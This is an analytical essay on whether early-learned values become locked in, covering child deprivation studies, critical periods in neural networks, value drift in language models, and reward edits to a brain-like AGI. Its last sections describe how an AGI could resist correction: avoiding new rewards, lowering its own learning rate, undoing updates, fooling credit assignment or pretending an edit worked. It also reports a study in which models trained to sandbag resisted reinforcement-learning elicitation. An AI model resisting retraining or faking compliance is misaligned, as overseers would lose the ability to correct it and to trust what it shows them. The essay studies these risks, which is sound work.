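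Foster care also reduced the symptoms of two attachment disorders. In one, children are withdrawn and don't seek comfort when upset. These symptoms fell after the children moved to a family. In the other, children approach strangers without caution and will go off with them. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that this behaviour faded more slowly in the Bucharest children, and faded more in those who had moved earlier. Some other studies have found that it persists after adoption, but a more recent one found that it declines.

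#### Whether age at placement still mattered later

Local authorities took over supervision of the foster families when the children were 54 months old, but the researchers have kept following the children. At eight, those assigned to foster care still had higher IQ scores than those assigned to institutions. By then, moving to foster care earlier had a modest advantage, which Nathan Fox and colleagues found in a test of processing speed. At 16, the foster care group was less irritable than the institutional group, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2022 that the foster care group's average IQ was 9 points higher at 18.

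The most recent report, by Mens and colleagues, covers 93 of the original 136 participants at about age 22, but only their weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measures. The foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the group assigned to institutions. Participants placed in foster care later had higher long-term blood sugar, but age at placement was not related to any other measure. So the benefit of foster care has lasted better than the benefit of early placement, at least on the outcomes measured so far.

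The trial can't show whether there is a sensitive period, because the researchers randomised who went to foster care but not how old each child was at the time. A child who moved at 28 months had also spent longer in an institution than one who moved at 10 months, so the effect of age can't be separated from the effect of longer deprivation. Many children assigned to institutional care also left it later, because the project did not interfere with their placements. By about age 12, children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. These moves probably made the benefits of foster care look smaller than they were.

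The same paper reports how the children learned from reward at about age 12. Those assigned to foster care responded to rewards much like children from ordinary families, while those assigned to institutions responded less. Early neglect may have changed how strongly the children learned from any reward, without fixing a particular value. In a machine, this would be closer to a bad setting for the learning process than to a goal that is hard to change.

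### Children adopted from Romania into Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study follows 165 children who moved from Romanian institutions to British families and 52 children adopted within the UK. The Romanian children had spent between 1 and 43 months in severe deprivation, according to *Is there evidence of a causal link*. They were not randomly assigned to different lengths of deprivation, but *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains why comparing them is still fairly free of selection bias. The children had entered the institutions very early, and almost none left until the Romanian government fell in 1989. A child's time in deprivation therefore depended mainly on when the child was born, rather than on whether someone chose the child for being healthy or appealing.

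The researchers found a threshold at six months. Children who had spent less time than this in an institution were largely unaffected, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, while those who had spent longer did worse at every age. As adults, they still had more symptoms resembling autism and attention deficit disorder, more emotional problems, and more of the indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers seen in Bucharest, but their early cognitive impairment had gone. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that about a fifth of the adoptees with more than six months of deprivation had been free of problems at every assessment.

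Some of the remaining problems may respond to treatment. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, published in 2026, reports that adoptees who had psychological therapy or special educational support in childhood tended to improve more in IQ and in all of these areas except emotional problems, which it did not include among them. The link remained after the researchers allowed for how long each child had been deprived. But families chose whether to seek help, and those that did may have differed in other ways that helped.

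The friendliness towards strangers is the symptom most like a learned value. In an institution where staff came and went, a child who approached any adult might have got more attention than one who waited for a favourite. If children learned the friendliness from this reward, its persistence in a family with devoted parents would be a case of moderate lock-in. But the researchers didn't observe how the institutions rewarded the behaviour, and the deprivation might equally have disturbed the development of whatever makes other children wary.

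Nelson and colleagues describe human attachment as having a sensitive period, and filial imprinting as probably having a critical one, with permanent effects. The experiments in which chicks moved from one ball or hen to another don't support the claim about imprinting. The Romanian studies support the claim about human attachment and also show that the sensitive period is long, since a baby can spend several months with almost no individual care and still develop normally in a good home.

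### Bitter formula

Some babies can't tolerate ordinary formula made from cow's milk, so they drink a version with the milk proteins broken into small pieces, which makes it taste bitter and sour. Julie Mennella and Gary Beauchamp found in the 1990s that infants under about four months old drink it readily, while those who first taste it at seven or eight months strongly reject it.

In a trial published in 2004, Mennella and colleagues randomly assigned infants about two weeks old to one of four feeding plans lasting seven months. One group drank only ordinary formula and another drank only bitter formula. The other two drank bitter formula for three months, at different times, and ordinary formula for the other four. At the end, infants who had drunk the bitter formula accepted it better than those who hadn't, and they also accepted a similar brand they had never tasted. Seven months of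 bitter formula had more effect than three.

A second randomised trial, in 2011, varied the age at which infants first tasted the formula and how long they drank it. Mennella and colleagues proposed a sensitive period that ends at roughly three and a half months. The preference may last beyond infancy. In 2002 Mennella and Beauchamp reported that four- and five-year-olds who had drunk the bitter formula as babies were more likely to prefer sour juice than children who had drunk ordinary formula. These children were not randomised, though, and most had drunk the bitter formula because of a medical problem.

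This may be the best human example of an early preference that reward could have trained, because the bitter taste always came with food. But it is weak evidence that such preferences become fixed. No one tried to make the children dislike the taste afterwards, and a temporal-difference learner would also keep its value estimate for a flavour through months of drinking something else. Babies who reject the formula at seven months can also still come to like bitter things, as many adults do with coffee and beer.

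### What twin and adoption studies find

The deprivation studies concern children whose early care was far outside the ordinary range. Behaviour geneticists ask whether ordinary differences between homes have lasting effects. They divide the variation between people into three parts: A, due to genes; C, due to the environment that children in one family share; and E, everything else.

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If r(MZ) is the correlation between identical twins on some trait, and r(DZ) is the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest model gives:

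r(MZ) = A + C

r(DZ) = ½A + C

Solving these gives C = 2r(DZ) − r(MZ). If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes gives these as the typical values for adult traits but warns that they are a gross simplification. He puts C at about zero for adult personality. Knowing that someone's adoptive parents divorced or had problems with anger or drugs would barely help predict whether that person will be anxious or happy as an adult.

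The model's assumptions can fail. If some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few, so the model underestimates C. Adoption studies avoid this problem because they can compare unrelated children who grew up in the same home. Byrnes notes that these studies also often find C near zero for adult traits. Both kinds of study mostly cover families who live in rich countries and are not in severe poverty.

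Early experiences can leave lasting marks even when C is near zero, because C measures only how much the things siblings share make them more alike. If a burst tomato puts only one of two brothers off tomatoes for life, the effect counts towards E, which makes up about half of the variation. A trapped prior of the kind that Scott Alexander describes would not show up in C. But E also includes measurement error and luck in adult life, and Byrnes cites a review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron in which measured differences in how parents, friends and teachers treated siblings explained almost nothing.

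Studies that track the family's influence as people age bear more directly on lock-in, because they show whether what people learn at home fades. In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported that political attitudes in childhood and adolescence reflect only environmental influences, but that genes had a substantial influence among people in their early twenties who had left home. This genetic influence lasted through adult life. Laura Koenig and colleagues found in 2005 that the family still accounted for 18% of the variation in religiousness among male twins in adulthood, down from 56% in adolescence, while the genetic share rose from 12% to 44%. The adolescent figures relied on the men's memories.

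### Byrnes's inference from heredity

Byrnes explains these findings as the result of continuous learning. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that as people move, change jobs, make friends and fall in love, they try many ways of thinking and behaving and keep those that suit them, a process he calls "shaking the jar". Siblings would then drift apart because their innate reward functions differ, while identical twins would end up alike.

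He also argues that parents never had much control over a child's rewards. A parent can't see a defiant thought, may praise a child who has misbehaved without getting caught, and may offer praise the child doesn't want. A child who enjoys defiance is rewarded at the moment of defiance, perhaps thousands of times a day, compared with a few instances of praise. On this view, the small effect of parents shows only that their praise is a minor part of what the child finds rewarding, and early rewards could still leave a trace.

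Like Lorenz's gosling, a person who leaves home gets new company but keeps most of the same drives, so leaving home is not a close parallel to a reward edit. If adults drift towards what their drives reward, their learned values could still change, which is what matters for lock-in. But they had those drives in childhood too, so they may be returning to preferences that their families had only suppressed.

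Genes can also make a trait heritable without acting through the reward function. Byrnes repeats a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society treats red-haired children so badly that they do poorly on IQ tests. Genes for red hair would then look like genes for low IQ. Similarly, a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that people who are genetically small and weak have more to fear from aggressive people, so they could learn to be more anxious even with the same reward function as everyone else.

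### Attitudes that change in adult life

Byrnes's other main evidence is cultural change, such as the shift in American opinion on gay marriage. Gallup found 27% of Americans in favour in 1996 and about 70% in the early 2020s. That is a large shift, but Byrnes overstates it when he says that almost everyone once opposed gay marriage and almost nobody does now.

A country's opinions can change without anyone changing their mind, because younger people with different views replace older people who die. In 2012 Dawn Baunach separated the two effects in American surveys from 1988 to 2010, and found that most of the rise in support for gay marriage came from people changing their views. Many of those people had grown up when hardly anyone around them supported gay marriage, so this is good evidence that their upbringing had not strongly locked in this moral attitude.

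Byrnes's best example, gay marriage, may not be typical. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) looked at 183 attitudes and behaviours in surveys that questioned the same Americans up to three times between 2006 and 2014. Their results fitted a model of settled dispositions better than one of continual updating. Most changes between interviews were short-lived or were measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on public behaviour and prominent issues. Gay marriage was among the most prominent issues of the period, so it may belong to the category where adults change most.

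### Where people do get stuck

Avoidance could explain one of the exceptions Byrnes allows, childhood phobias that last into adulthood. It can't explain regional accents, since people who move hear the new accent every day. An accent is a skill and a habit more than a goal, so it resembles a finch's song more than a preference for a mate. But a person who values fitting in can move to a place with a different accent and still be unable to drop the old one. A learner could likewise have up-to-date values and still be held back by skills and habits it learned early.

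Byrnes also limits his claim to ordinary childhoods, leaving out flagrant abuse and neglect. The Romanian studies and Harlow's monkey experiments fall outside that limit. The findings are consistent if children need a minimum of care from at least one attentive person and differences above that minimum matter little for adult personality. Twin studies can't show where the minimum lies, because they include very few families below it.

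A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a different objection, which also applies to ordinary childhoods. Even if nothing prevents a person from changing, what they learn depends on which rewards they meet, and early experience influences where they look. A child whose family never reads may not take up books, and so may never discover that they would enjoy them. The commenter doubted that this is true lock-in, because a learner that can change in many ways rarely gets stuck where no small change would be an improvement, but reaching a very different way of life could take longer than a lifetime.

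Byrnes and the commenter agree about how people learn but disagree about how much of life an ordinary adult explores. Kiley and Vaisey's surveys can't show who is right, because a person whose town, job and friends stay the same will meet the same rewards every year and give the same answers whether or not they could still change. It would be more useful to compare people whose surroundings changed a great deal in adulthood with people whose surroundings did not, matched on their answers before the change.

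## Critical periods in artificial neural networks

An ordinary artificial neural network consists of layers of adjustable numbers called weights and has no counterpart to the mechanisms that limit plasticity in the brain. If early training still has lasting effects on such a network, early learning can become locked in without those mechanisms.

### Blurred photographs

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017, final version 2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto copied the kitten experiments using a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 pixels square to 8 and enlarged it again, which blurs it much as a cataract would. They then trained the network on the sharp originals for 160 epochs (passes through the training set).

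Achille and colleagues trained networks on blurred photographs for varying lengths of time, then on sharp ones for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp photographs. They also moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. It did the most harm at around epoch 30, when accuracy normally rises fastest, and little or none later.

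Early training on random noise did less harm than early training on blurred photographs, because the network learns nothing about photographs from noise but wrongly learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. Similarly, closing both of a kitten's eyes does less damage than closing one.

Two other early faults had no lasting effect, and the networks recovered quickly once the experimenters corrected them. In one test the photographs were upside down, and in the other the experimenters scrambled the labels, so that a network might learn to call every cat a truck.

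Scrambling the labels is the closest of these tests to a reward edit, because the photographs stay the same and the right answers change. A network that can already tell cats from trucks only has to relearn which name goes with which, and it can do that in its last layer. A network first trained on blurred photographs lacks the features that would tell them apart. So early training seems to fix the features a network can detect more firmly than the outputs it links to them.

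But this is supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, so training always exposes the network's errors. A learner that acts on its own value estimates may avoid the situations that would correct it.

### Information in the weights

To explain the effect, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which is roughly how much the network's answers change when someone changes its weights slightly. They summed it over all the weights:

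information = E[‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for photograph x. The gradient, ∇, is how fast the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight, and E is an average over photographs and the labels the network itself would give them.

The information rose steeply at first, then fell once accuracy levelled off. A network's sensitivity to temporary blur followed almost the same curve. In a normal network, most of the information was in the middle layers. Blur moved it towards the top layers, which process the overall appearance of a photograph. If the blur ended early, the information could return to the middle layers, but if it lasted a long time, the distribution barely changed afterwards.

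Achille and colleagues suggest that brains may likewise lose connections because they have lost this flexibility. If so, the dendritic spines that a finch loses during consolidation could be a result of lock-in rather than its cause. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody changed the information in the weights while keeping everything else the same.

### Competition in linear networks

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* reports that the effect grew with the number of layers. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the cause in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a table of weights. The network has no biochemistry and lacks the complications of ordinary networks, such as units that stop responding. They kept the learning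 rate constant.

One experiment used a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and stopped one of them from learning for the first 150 epochs. The other pathway learned everything, and the blocked one contributed almost nothing even after it could learn again. Blocking a pathway for the same length of time starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect.

The reason is easiest to see with two layers. Suppose a pathway's layers have strengths p and q, so that it contributes p × q to the output. Training changes them at these rates:

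rate of change of p = q × (target − total output)

rate of change of q = p × (target − total output)

In a network with two pathways of two layers each, the speed at which a layer learns depends on the strength of the other layer in its pathway. If both layers start at strength 1 in one pathway and 0.1 in the other, the first pathway contributes a hundred times as much to the output, and that ratio stays the same as both grow. With a target output of 10, the pathways end up contributing about 9.9 and 0.1. In deeper networks, the stronger pathway's share increases during training. Once the total reaches the target, the error is zero and neither pathway learns any more, although the learning rate has not changed. This resembles the blocking seen in some imprinted chicks.

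The two pathways together still produce the right output, so this experiment shows lasting effects on how the network stores information, but not on its output. Kleinman and colleagues tested for lasting effects on output with a network that fills in the missing entries of a table, as a recommendation system fills in missing film ratings. They trained it first on a table built from ten underlying patterns and then on one built from five. With 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible, long training on the first table made the network worse at the second. With 3,000 or 4,000 visible, training on the first table made no difference.

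A one-layer network showed no such effect. The simplest temporal-difference rule, which stores one number per situation, is like that network. A deep network that estimates value could keep more of its early training, but this result suggests it would do so mainly where later experience leaves several answers possible. After a reward edit, those would be the situations the new training had not covered.

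*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes the two-pathway result from a general loss of the ability to learn, because the experimenters created a fault in one half of the network and the other half compensated. A brain-like AGI would show this effect only if some part of it had a similar head start.

### Raising the learning rate again

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could undo the effects of early blur. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced their result with ResNet-18, a standard image network, and then undid most of the effect by changing one setting.

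The learning rate in this experiment starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs of blur it is below 0.005. When Pawlak reset it to 0.1 at the end of the blurred stage, the network nearly caught up with one trained only on sharp photographs. In a related test, where the network trained first on 1,000 photographs and then on the full set, resetting the rate closed the gap completely.

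Achille and colleagues had found a critical period even when the learning rate stayed constant instead of falling. But their rate for these photographs was 0.001, a hundredth of Pawlak's reset value, so they didn't test whether a high rate would repair the damage. Of the three strengths of lock-in, the network first trained on blurred images shows the moderate one, because ordinary further training failed and a special treatment mostly worked.

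The size of the effect also depends on the type of fault. Changes in brightness left no gap in accuracy, fog or motion blur left a gap of less than two percentage points, and pixelation left a larger one. When Pawlak corrupted only some of the ten categories, the network later confused them with the others even though its overall accuracy stayed high, and resetting the rate helped less. Designers who checked only overall performance could miss such a fault.

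A high learning rate also changes everything else the network has learned. That matters little for a photograph classifier that will train on the full set again, but an AGI could lose much more.

### When language models acquire the values they express

Unlike photograph classifiers, which have no preferences, language models at least express them. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining). They then give it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). In a third stage, they train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference optimisation).

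*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured when a model's expressed values change during the last two stages of training. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to versions of the model saved at many points in training. Each version answered each question five times, and another model, GPT-4o, judged how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements themselves and agreed with 92% of them.

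Fine-tuning quickly changed a small Llama 3 model's answers about immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Each version moved towards the most common stance in its training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

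Preference optimisation then had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, and describe the changes as minimal, though this is truer of some topics than others. PPO made answers on abortion 5 points more supportive, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, a larger change than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

The researchers suspected that the data were responsible, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually differ in style but seldom in stance. They built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

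PPO changed almost nothing in either direction, but the cause is a term in its training objective:

score = reward − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed since fine-tuning, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that change. With a smaller β, the model moved further. The early model therefore acts as a template, like a finch's memory of its tutor's song. If designers changed the reward but kept this term, training would still favor staying close to the early model.

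#### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a different kind of persistence, which it calls elasticity. When further training disturbs a model already trained to behave well, the model tends to lose that behaviour and keep what it learned in pretraining. The effect grows with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining text, though cost kept the researchers from testing it over a model's whole training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the effect to the pretraining text being vastly larger than the data developers use to improve behaviour. It adds that models with deeper training in good behaviour revert faster.

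This is compatible with *Value Drifts* if the amount of training and how much it contradicts earlier training matter more than which stage came first. In *Value Drifts*, the effects of fine-tuning persisted through preference optimisation partly because the standard preference data barely contradicted them. Elasticity concerns a very large amount of early training followed by a much smaller amount of later training, which is closer to the situation of designers who edit the reward of a system that has been learning for years.

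Starting earlier isn't always better. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights. They added material about harmful content, such as explanations of why it is harmful and examples of refusing requests, from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the least likely to continue a harmful prompt. Starting at the beginning worked best with a generation method that discards continuations the model itself flags as harmful. If a simple critical period governed this learning, the earliest start should have worked best in both cases, particularly since it also gave the model the most safety material.

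All of these models learned mainly by imitating text, and the experiments measured what they wrote. A model can change its stance on immigration without ever having had a goal about immigration. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a value function that drives an agent's choices, except for the PPO results, which showed how a training objective can keep a learner close to its earlier behavior.

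### Agents trained on one goal and then another

The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) come closer to that case because they learned from reward. Each agent moved through small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. After 3 million steps, 96 of the agents trained for another 3 million on a second object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

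The agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they would have without the overlap.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training adjusts only the features of the current goal, until the goal's value reaches a target. In a simplified version, every feature is equally easy to learn and the target is 1. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red ring now starts at 0.5, so training on it adds 0.25 each to red and ring. The table applies this arithmetic to both orders.

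| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An agent that trained on the cross first would choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though its most recent training rewarded rings. The real agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour.

Across all the experiments, including some with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze, a version of the model given only the last stage of training predicted the agent's preferred object in 77.3% of clear cases. A version that used both stages but ignored their order reached 87.1%, and the full model reached 87.7%. So the first goal strongly affected the agent's later preferences, but coming first gave it little extra advantage overall. If there had been a critical period, order should have mattered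 much more.

In the experiments that showed this persistence, the old object was absent from the second stage, so the agents never learned that it no longer earned a reward. In Brown and Young's equations, an unrewarded object loses value if it is present during training, which suggests that including the old goal in the new mazes would weaken the agent's attachment to it.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network. They measured only the agents' choices, not their value estimates. Some of the weak learning about second goals may come from the general loss of learning ability that affects reinforcement learners after long training.

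*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), a simulation study, did contradict what its learners had learned, by swapping the values of two rewarded states after training. All the learners that planned with a model of their world adapted and recovered their performance. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing the rewards of a model-based learner, but the simulated worlds were simple and the learners had no long history to overcome.

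The effect of a long history depends on how the learner weighs old experience. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The learner counts how often each choice has brought reward and chooses each in proportion to that count. Suppose the rule has brought reward 100 times and the task never has, and designers then reward only the task. Ignoring a small initial bias, the learner already breaks the rule a fifth of the time after 25 new experiences, and half the time after 100. If the rule had brought reward 1,000 times, these figures would be 250 and 1,000.

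Brennan and colleagues find that limited memory weakens this protection. Retaining past experience also mattered in the small neural networks they ran, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

If a learner weights all its experiences equally, its learning rate after n experiences is 1/n. The rate keeps falling, so an early value becomes harder to change the longer it has lasted. With a constant learning rate, a value that had settled after a hundred experiences would be as easy to change as one that had lasted for a thousand.

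## What a later reward edit would do to a brain-like AGI

Several factors determine how a reward edit affects a learner's values, including how heavily the learner weighs its past. The temporal-difference rule lets us compare these factors.

### One edit under different conditions

Suppose a brain-like AGI has learned that some object is worth 1, and its designers then edit the reward function so that the object brings 0. If nothing good or bad follows an encounter with the object, the rule has no later situation to take into account. After n encounters, the value is:

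V = r + (V₀ − r)(1 − α)ⁿ

Here V₀ is the value before the edit, r is the reward after it and α is the learning rate.

With α at 0.1, the value falls to about 0.35 after ten encounters. With α at 0.001, it is still 0.99 after ten encounters and takes 1,000 to fall to about 0.37. If the AGI never meets the object again, the value stays at 1 at any learning rate.

If there is a template, the designers have edited only part of the reward. When an early memory inside the reward function still gives a reward of 0.6 for the object, the value settles at 0.6 and more encounters don't change it. Without a template, and with α at 0.1, the value falls to about 0.59 at the fifth encounter. A designer who checked only at that point couldn't tell whether the value was still falling or had settled.

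In the reverse case, the AGI avoids an object that it values at −1, and the designers change the object's reward to 1. The table shows both cases under the same conditions.

| Condition | Liked object (value 1, new reward 0) | Avoided object (value −1, new reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, 10 encounters | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| α = 0.001, 10 encounters | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| α = 0.001, 1,000 encounters | 0.37 | 0.26 |
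| No encounters | 1 | −1 |
| Template adds 0.6 to the liked object's reward or takes 0.6 from the avoided one's, many encounters | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The delays from slow learning and avoidance multiply. An AGI that tried the avoided object once every 100 choices would need about 700 choices to raise the object's value above 0 with α at 0.1, and about 69,000 with α at 0.001. If a template subtracted more than 1 from the reward, the AGI would keep avoiding the object no matter how much exposure it had.

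### Telling the AGI about the edit

A person who hears that a restaurant has got worse can stop going there without eating another bad meal. Designers might hope to make a reward edit take effect faster in the same way, by telling the AGI what they have changed.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that knowing about a reward edit would be enough to change an AGI's desires. He thinks of a brain-like AGI as running two learning algorithms, one that learns facts about the world and one that adjusts desires according to reward. If someone tells Byrnes that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, his beliefs change and his desires stay the same. An AGI could likewise know that an object no longer brings any reward and still want it.

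Byrnes doesn't think the brain plans by adding up predicted rewards. A planner that did would respond to a reward edit as soon as it learned of it. A footnote to *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* considers whether someone called Carol will take cocaine. On his account, it depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind, which is a separate question from whether cocaine would bring her reward or whether she expects it to.

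Learning about the edit could still give the AGI a reason to leave the object alone, if it also wanted to do what its designers intended. But that would depend on the designers having already got this second value right.

### Who controls what holds a value in place

Most mechanisms that preserve early preferences in animals have a possible counterpart in a machine. Designers control many of these, though not always completely.

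| What preserves the old value | Animal example | Counterpart in a machine | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning slows | Visual cortex after its critical period | Falling learning rate | Designers |
| The learner stays away | Ducklings that avoid strange objects | Choosing by current estimates | Designers in training, mostly the AGI afterwards |
| An old memory survives | A chick's first ball | Old weights, or stored records of old rewards | Designers, if they know which situations to retrain on |
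| A memory is part of the reward | A finch's song template | Learned circuit inside the reward function | Designers, if they can find it |
| An innate bias favours the first object | A chick's bias towards heads and necks | Fixed term in the reward code | Designers |
| An exciting event stabilises the preference | A zebra finch's first courtship | None, unless someone builds one | Designers |

The learning rate is the easiest of these to change. Designers could raise it for the edit and lower it afterward, much as Pawlak did to repair an image classifier. To avoid changing the AGI's other values, they would have to know which of the network's parameters store the value they want to change.

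Designers can force exposure during training, but they lose much of this control once the AGI starts working in the world. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning then, so where it chooses to go would affect what it learns.

Many artificial learners store records of past experience and train on them again, a method called experience replay. After a reward edit, the old records still contain the old rewards. If half of the AGI's updates come from new encounters with a reward of 0 and half from old records with a reward of 1, the value settles at 0.5, which looks the same as the effect of a template. The designers can prevent this by rescoring the records with the new reward function. Rescored records also let the AGI learn from encounters it would not have sought, but only with things it has met before. An AGI that has always avoided an object will have few records of it to replay.

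Templates are harder to deal with because they are learned, so the designers can't read them in the code they wrote. Byrnes describes one kind that could mislead them. He thinks people have a learned circuit that detects other people, and that its learning rate is zero unless the senses pick up an actual person. The circuit still responds when someone only thinks about a person, which helps to explain how people can care about the suffering of those they will never meet. If designers changed which signs of a person a similar circuit in an AGI should respond to, the AGI might then work for months without direct contact with a person, and the circuit would not update during that time.

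The most thorough remedy, which has no equivalent in animals, is to retrain the AGI under the new reward function from a copy saved before the unwanted value formed. The AGI would lose everything it had learned since then, and the new training could produce a different unwanted value. Designers would also have to know roughly when the value formed, which can be early in training, as it was for the language models in *Value Drifts*.

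#### Where the animal comparison fails

Animals' sensitive periods close partly on a schedule set by evolution. An AGI would have no such schedule unless someone built one, and removing it from a program would be much easier than reopening an animal's sensitive period by injecting an enzyme into its brain.

Avoidance and blocking could still preserve an early value, though, and an AGI that learns slowly might do damage before its values adjusted to the new reward. Byrnes thinks an AGI's early training might stop mattering given unlimited time and experience, but he expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. He also notes that an AGI's early environment could be far stranger than any human childhood. An AGI may also be able to change its own code, while people have few ways of altering their own brains.

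### An agent that foresees the edit

Salzen and Meyer's chicks could not have known that three days with a second ball would change which ball they preferred. But a brain-like AGI might know that its designers can edit its reward function, and be able to predict how an edit would affect its values.

Suppose a brain-like AGI wants as many of its preferred objects as possible to exist next year. It expects to make 100 if it keeps its present values and 10 if the edit takes effect. It judges both outcomes by its present values, so it counts the edit as a loss of 90 objects, even though its later self would not mind. It would have a reason to prevent the edit by any means that lost it fewer than 90 objects.

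This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Byrnes illustrates it with a man who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and is years into a successful disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because his project would fail if he stopped caring about it.

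#### How it could resist

An AGI could deliberately bring about any of the conditions under which an edit fails. The simplest way is to stay away from whatever the new reward function favours, so that the AGI never learns to like it. Byrnes calls this kind of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". He has always avoided smoking, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted.

The AGI could also interfere with its own learning directly. Byrnes suggests that it might hack into itself and lower its learning rate, or build a successor that updates its desires differently. Or it could give itself a way to inspect each update and undo it before it takes effect.

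Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has described a subtler method. In principle, an agent that knew an unwanted reward was coming could vividly imagine doing something it already valued, so that the reward would strengthen that value instead. This could work because credit assignment, the step in which a learning algorithm works out which thoughts led to a reward, can use only what is in the learner's mind. Suppose a blindfolded person believes they are tasting a lollipop when an electrical device is stimulating their tongue. They won't come to value electrical stimulation, because they never had a thought about it that the reward could strengthen.

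Turner doubts that people can fool their own brains to this extent. The method would also require the agent to ignore its real situation whenever the reward arrived. It could do this for a rare and predictable event, but doing it all day would make it useless for anything else.

An AGI could also behave as if the edit had worked even if it hadn't. Byrnes points out that a desire can exist for years without affecting behaviour, as with his own wish to visit Paris, where he has never been. Designers who watched only what the AGI did might conclude that it had lost interest in the object, even though it was waiting for an opportunity.

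#### How strong the argument is

Byrnes calls the instrumental convergence argument "real and important" but thinks people can push it too far. He considers an AGI's resistance to changes in its desires a very strong default, but not inevitable. People fear brainwashing, yet they often welcome the ways their desires change over the decades and see themselves as older and wiser. He admits a cynic could call this a rationalisation, since people have little choice about it. Still, the example shows that an intelligent and ambitious agent can have other desires that lead it to accept some changes.

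A sceptic could reply that most people don't pursue distant goals single-mindedly enough to think of protecting them from change. A much more capable agent might think of it immediately, so people's tolerance of such change would be a poor guide to how the agent would react.

Whether an AGI would resist losing a value also depends on the kind of value. The man with the disarmament project wants a particular future, and losing that wish would make the future less likely. Someone who dislikes street noise has no similar reason to refuse a pill that would stop it bothering them. If an AGI is drawn to something only when it is nearby, the AGI may have no objection to losing that attraction. Byrnes argues that an AGI must have some desires about the future to be effective, so designers can't expect it to have only values it wouldn't mind losing.

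An AGI might also want to prevent an edit but fail because it doesn't know about the change or has no access to its own code.

#### Evidence from language models

Some experiments have tested whether an AI system can resist reinforcement learning by controlling what it tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform in specific ways, then used reinforcement learning to try to draw out the models' full abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted this training and still performed well on related tasks.

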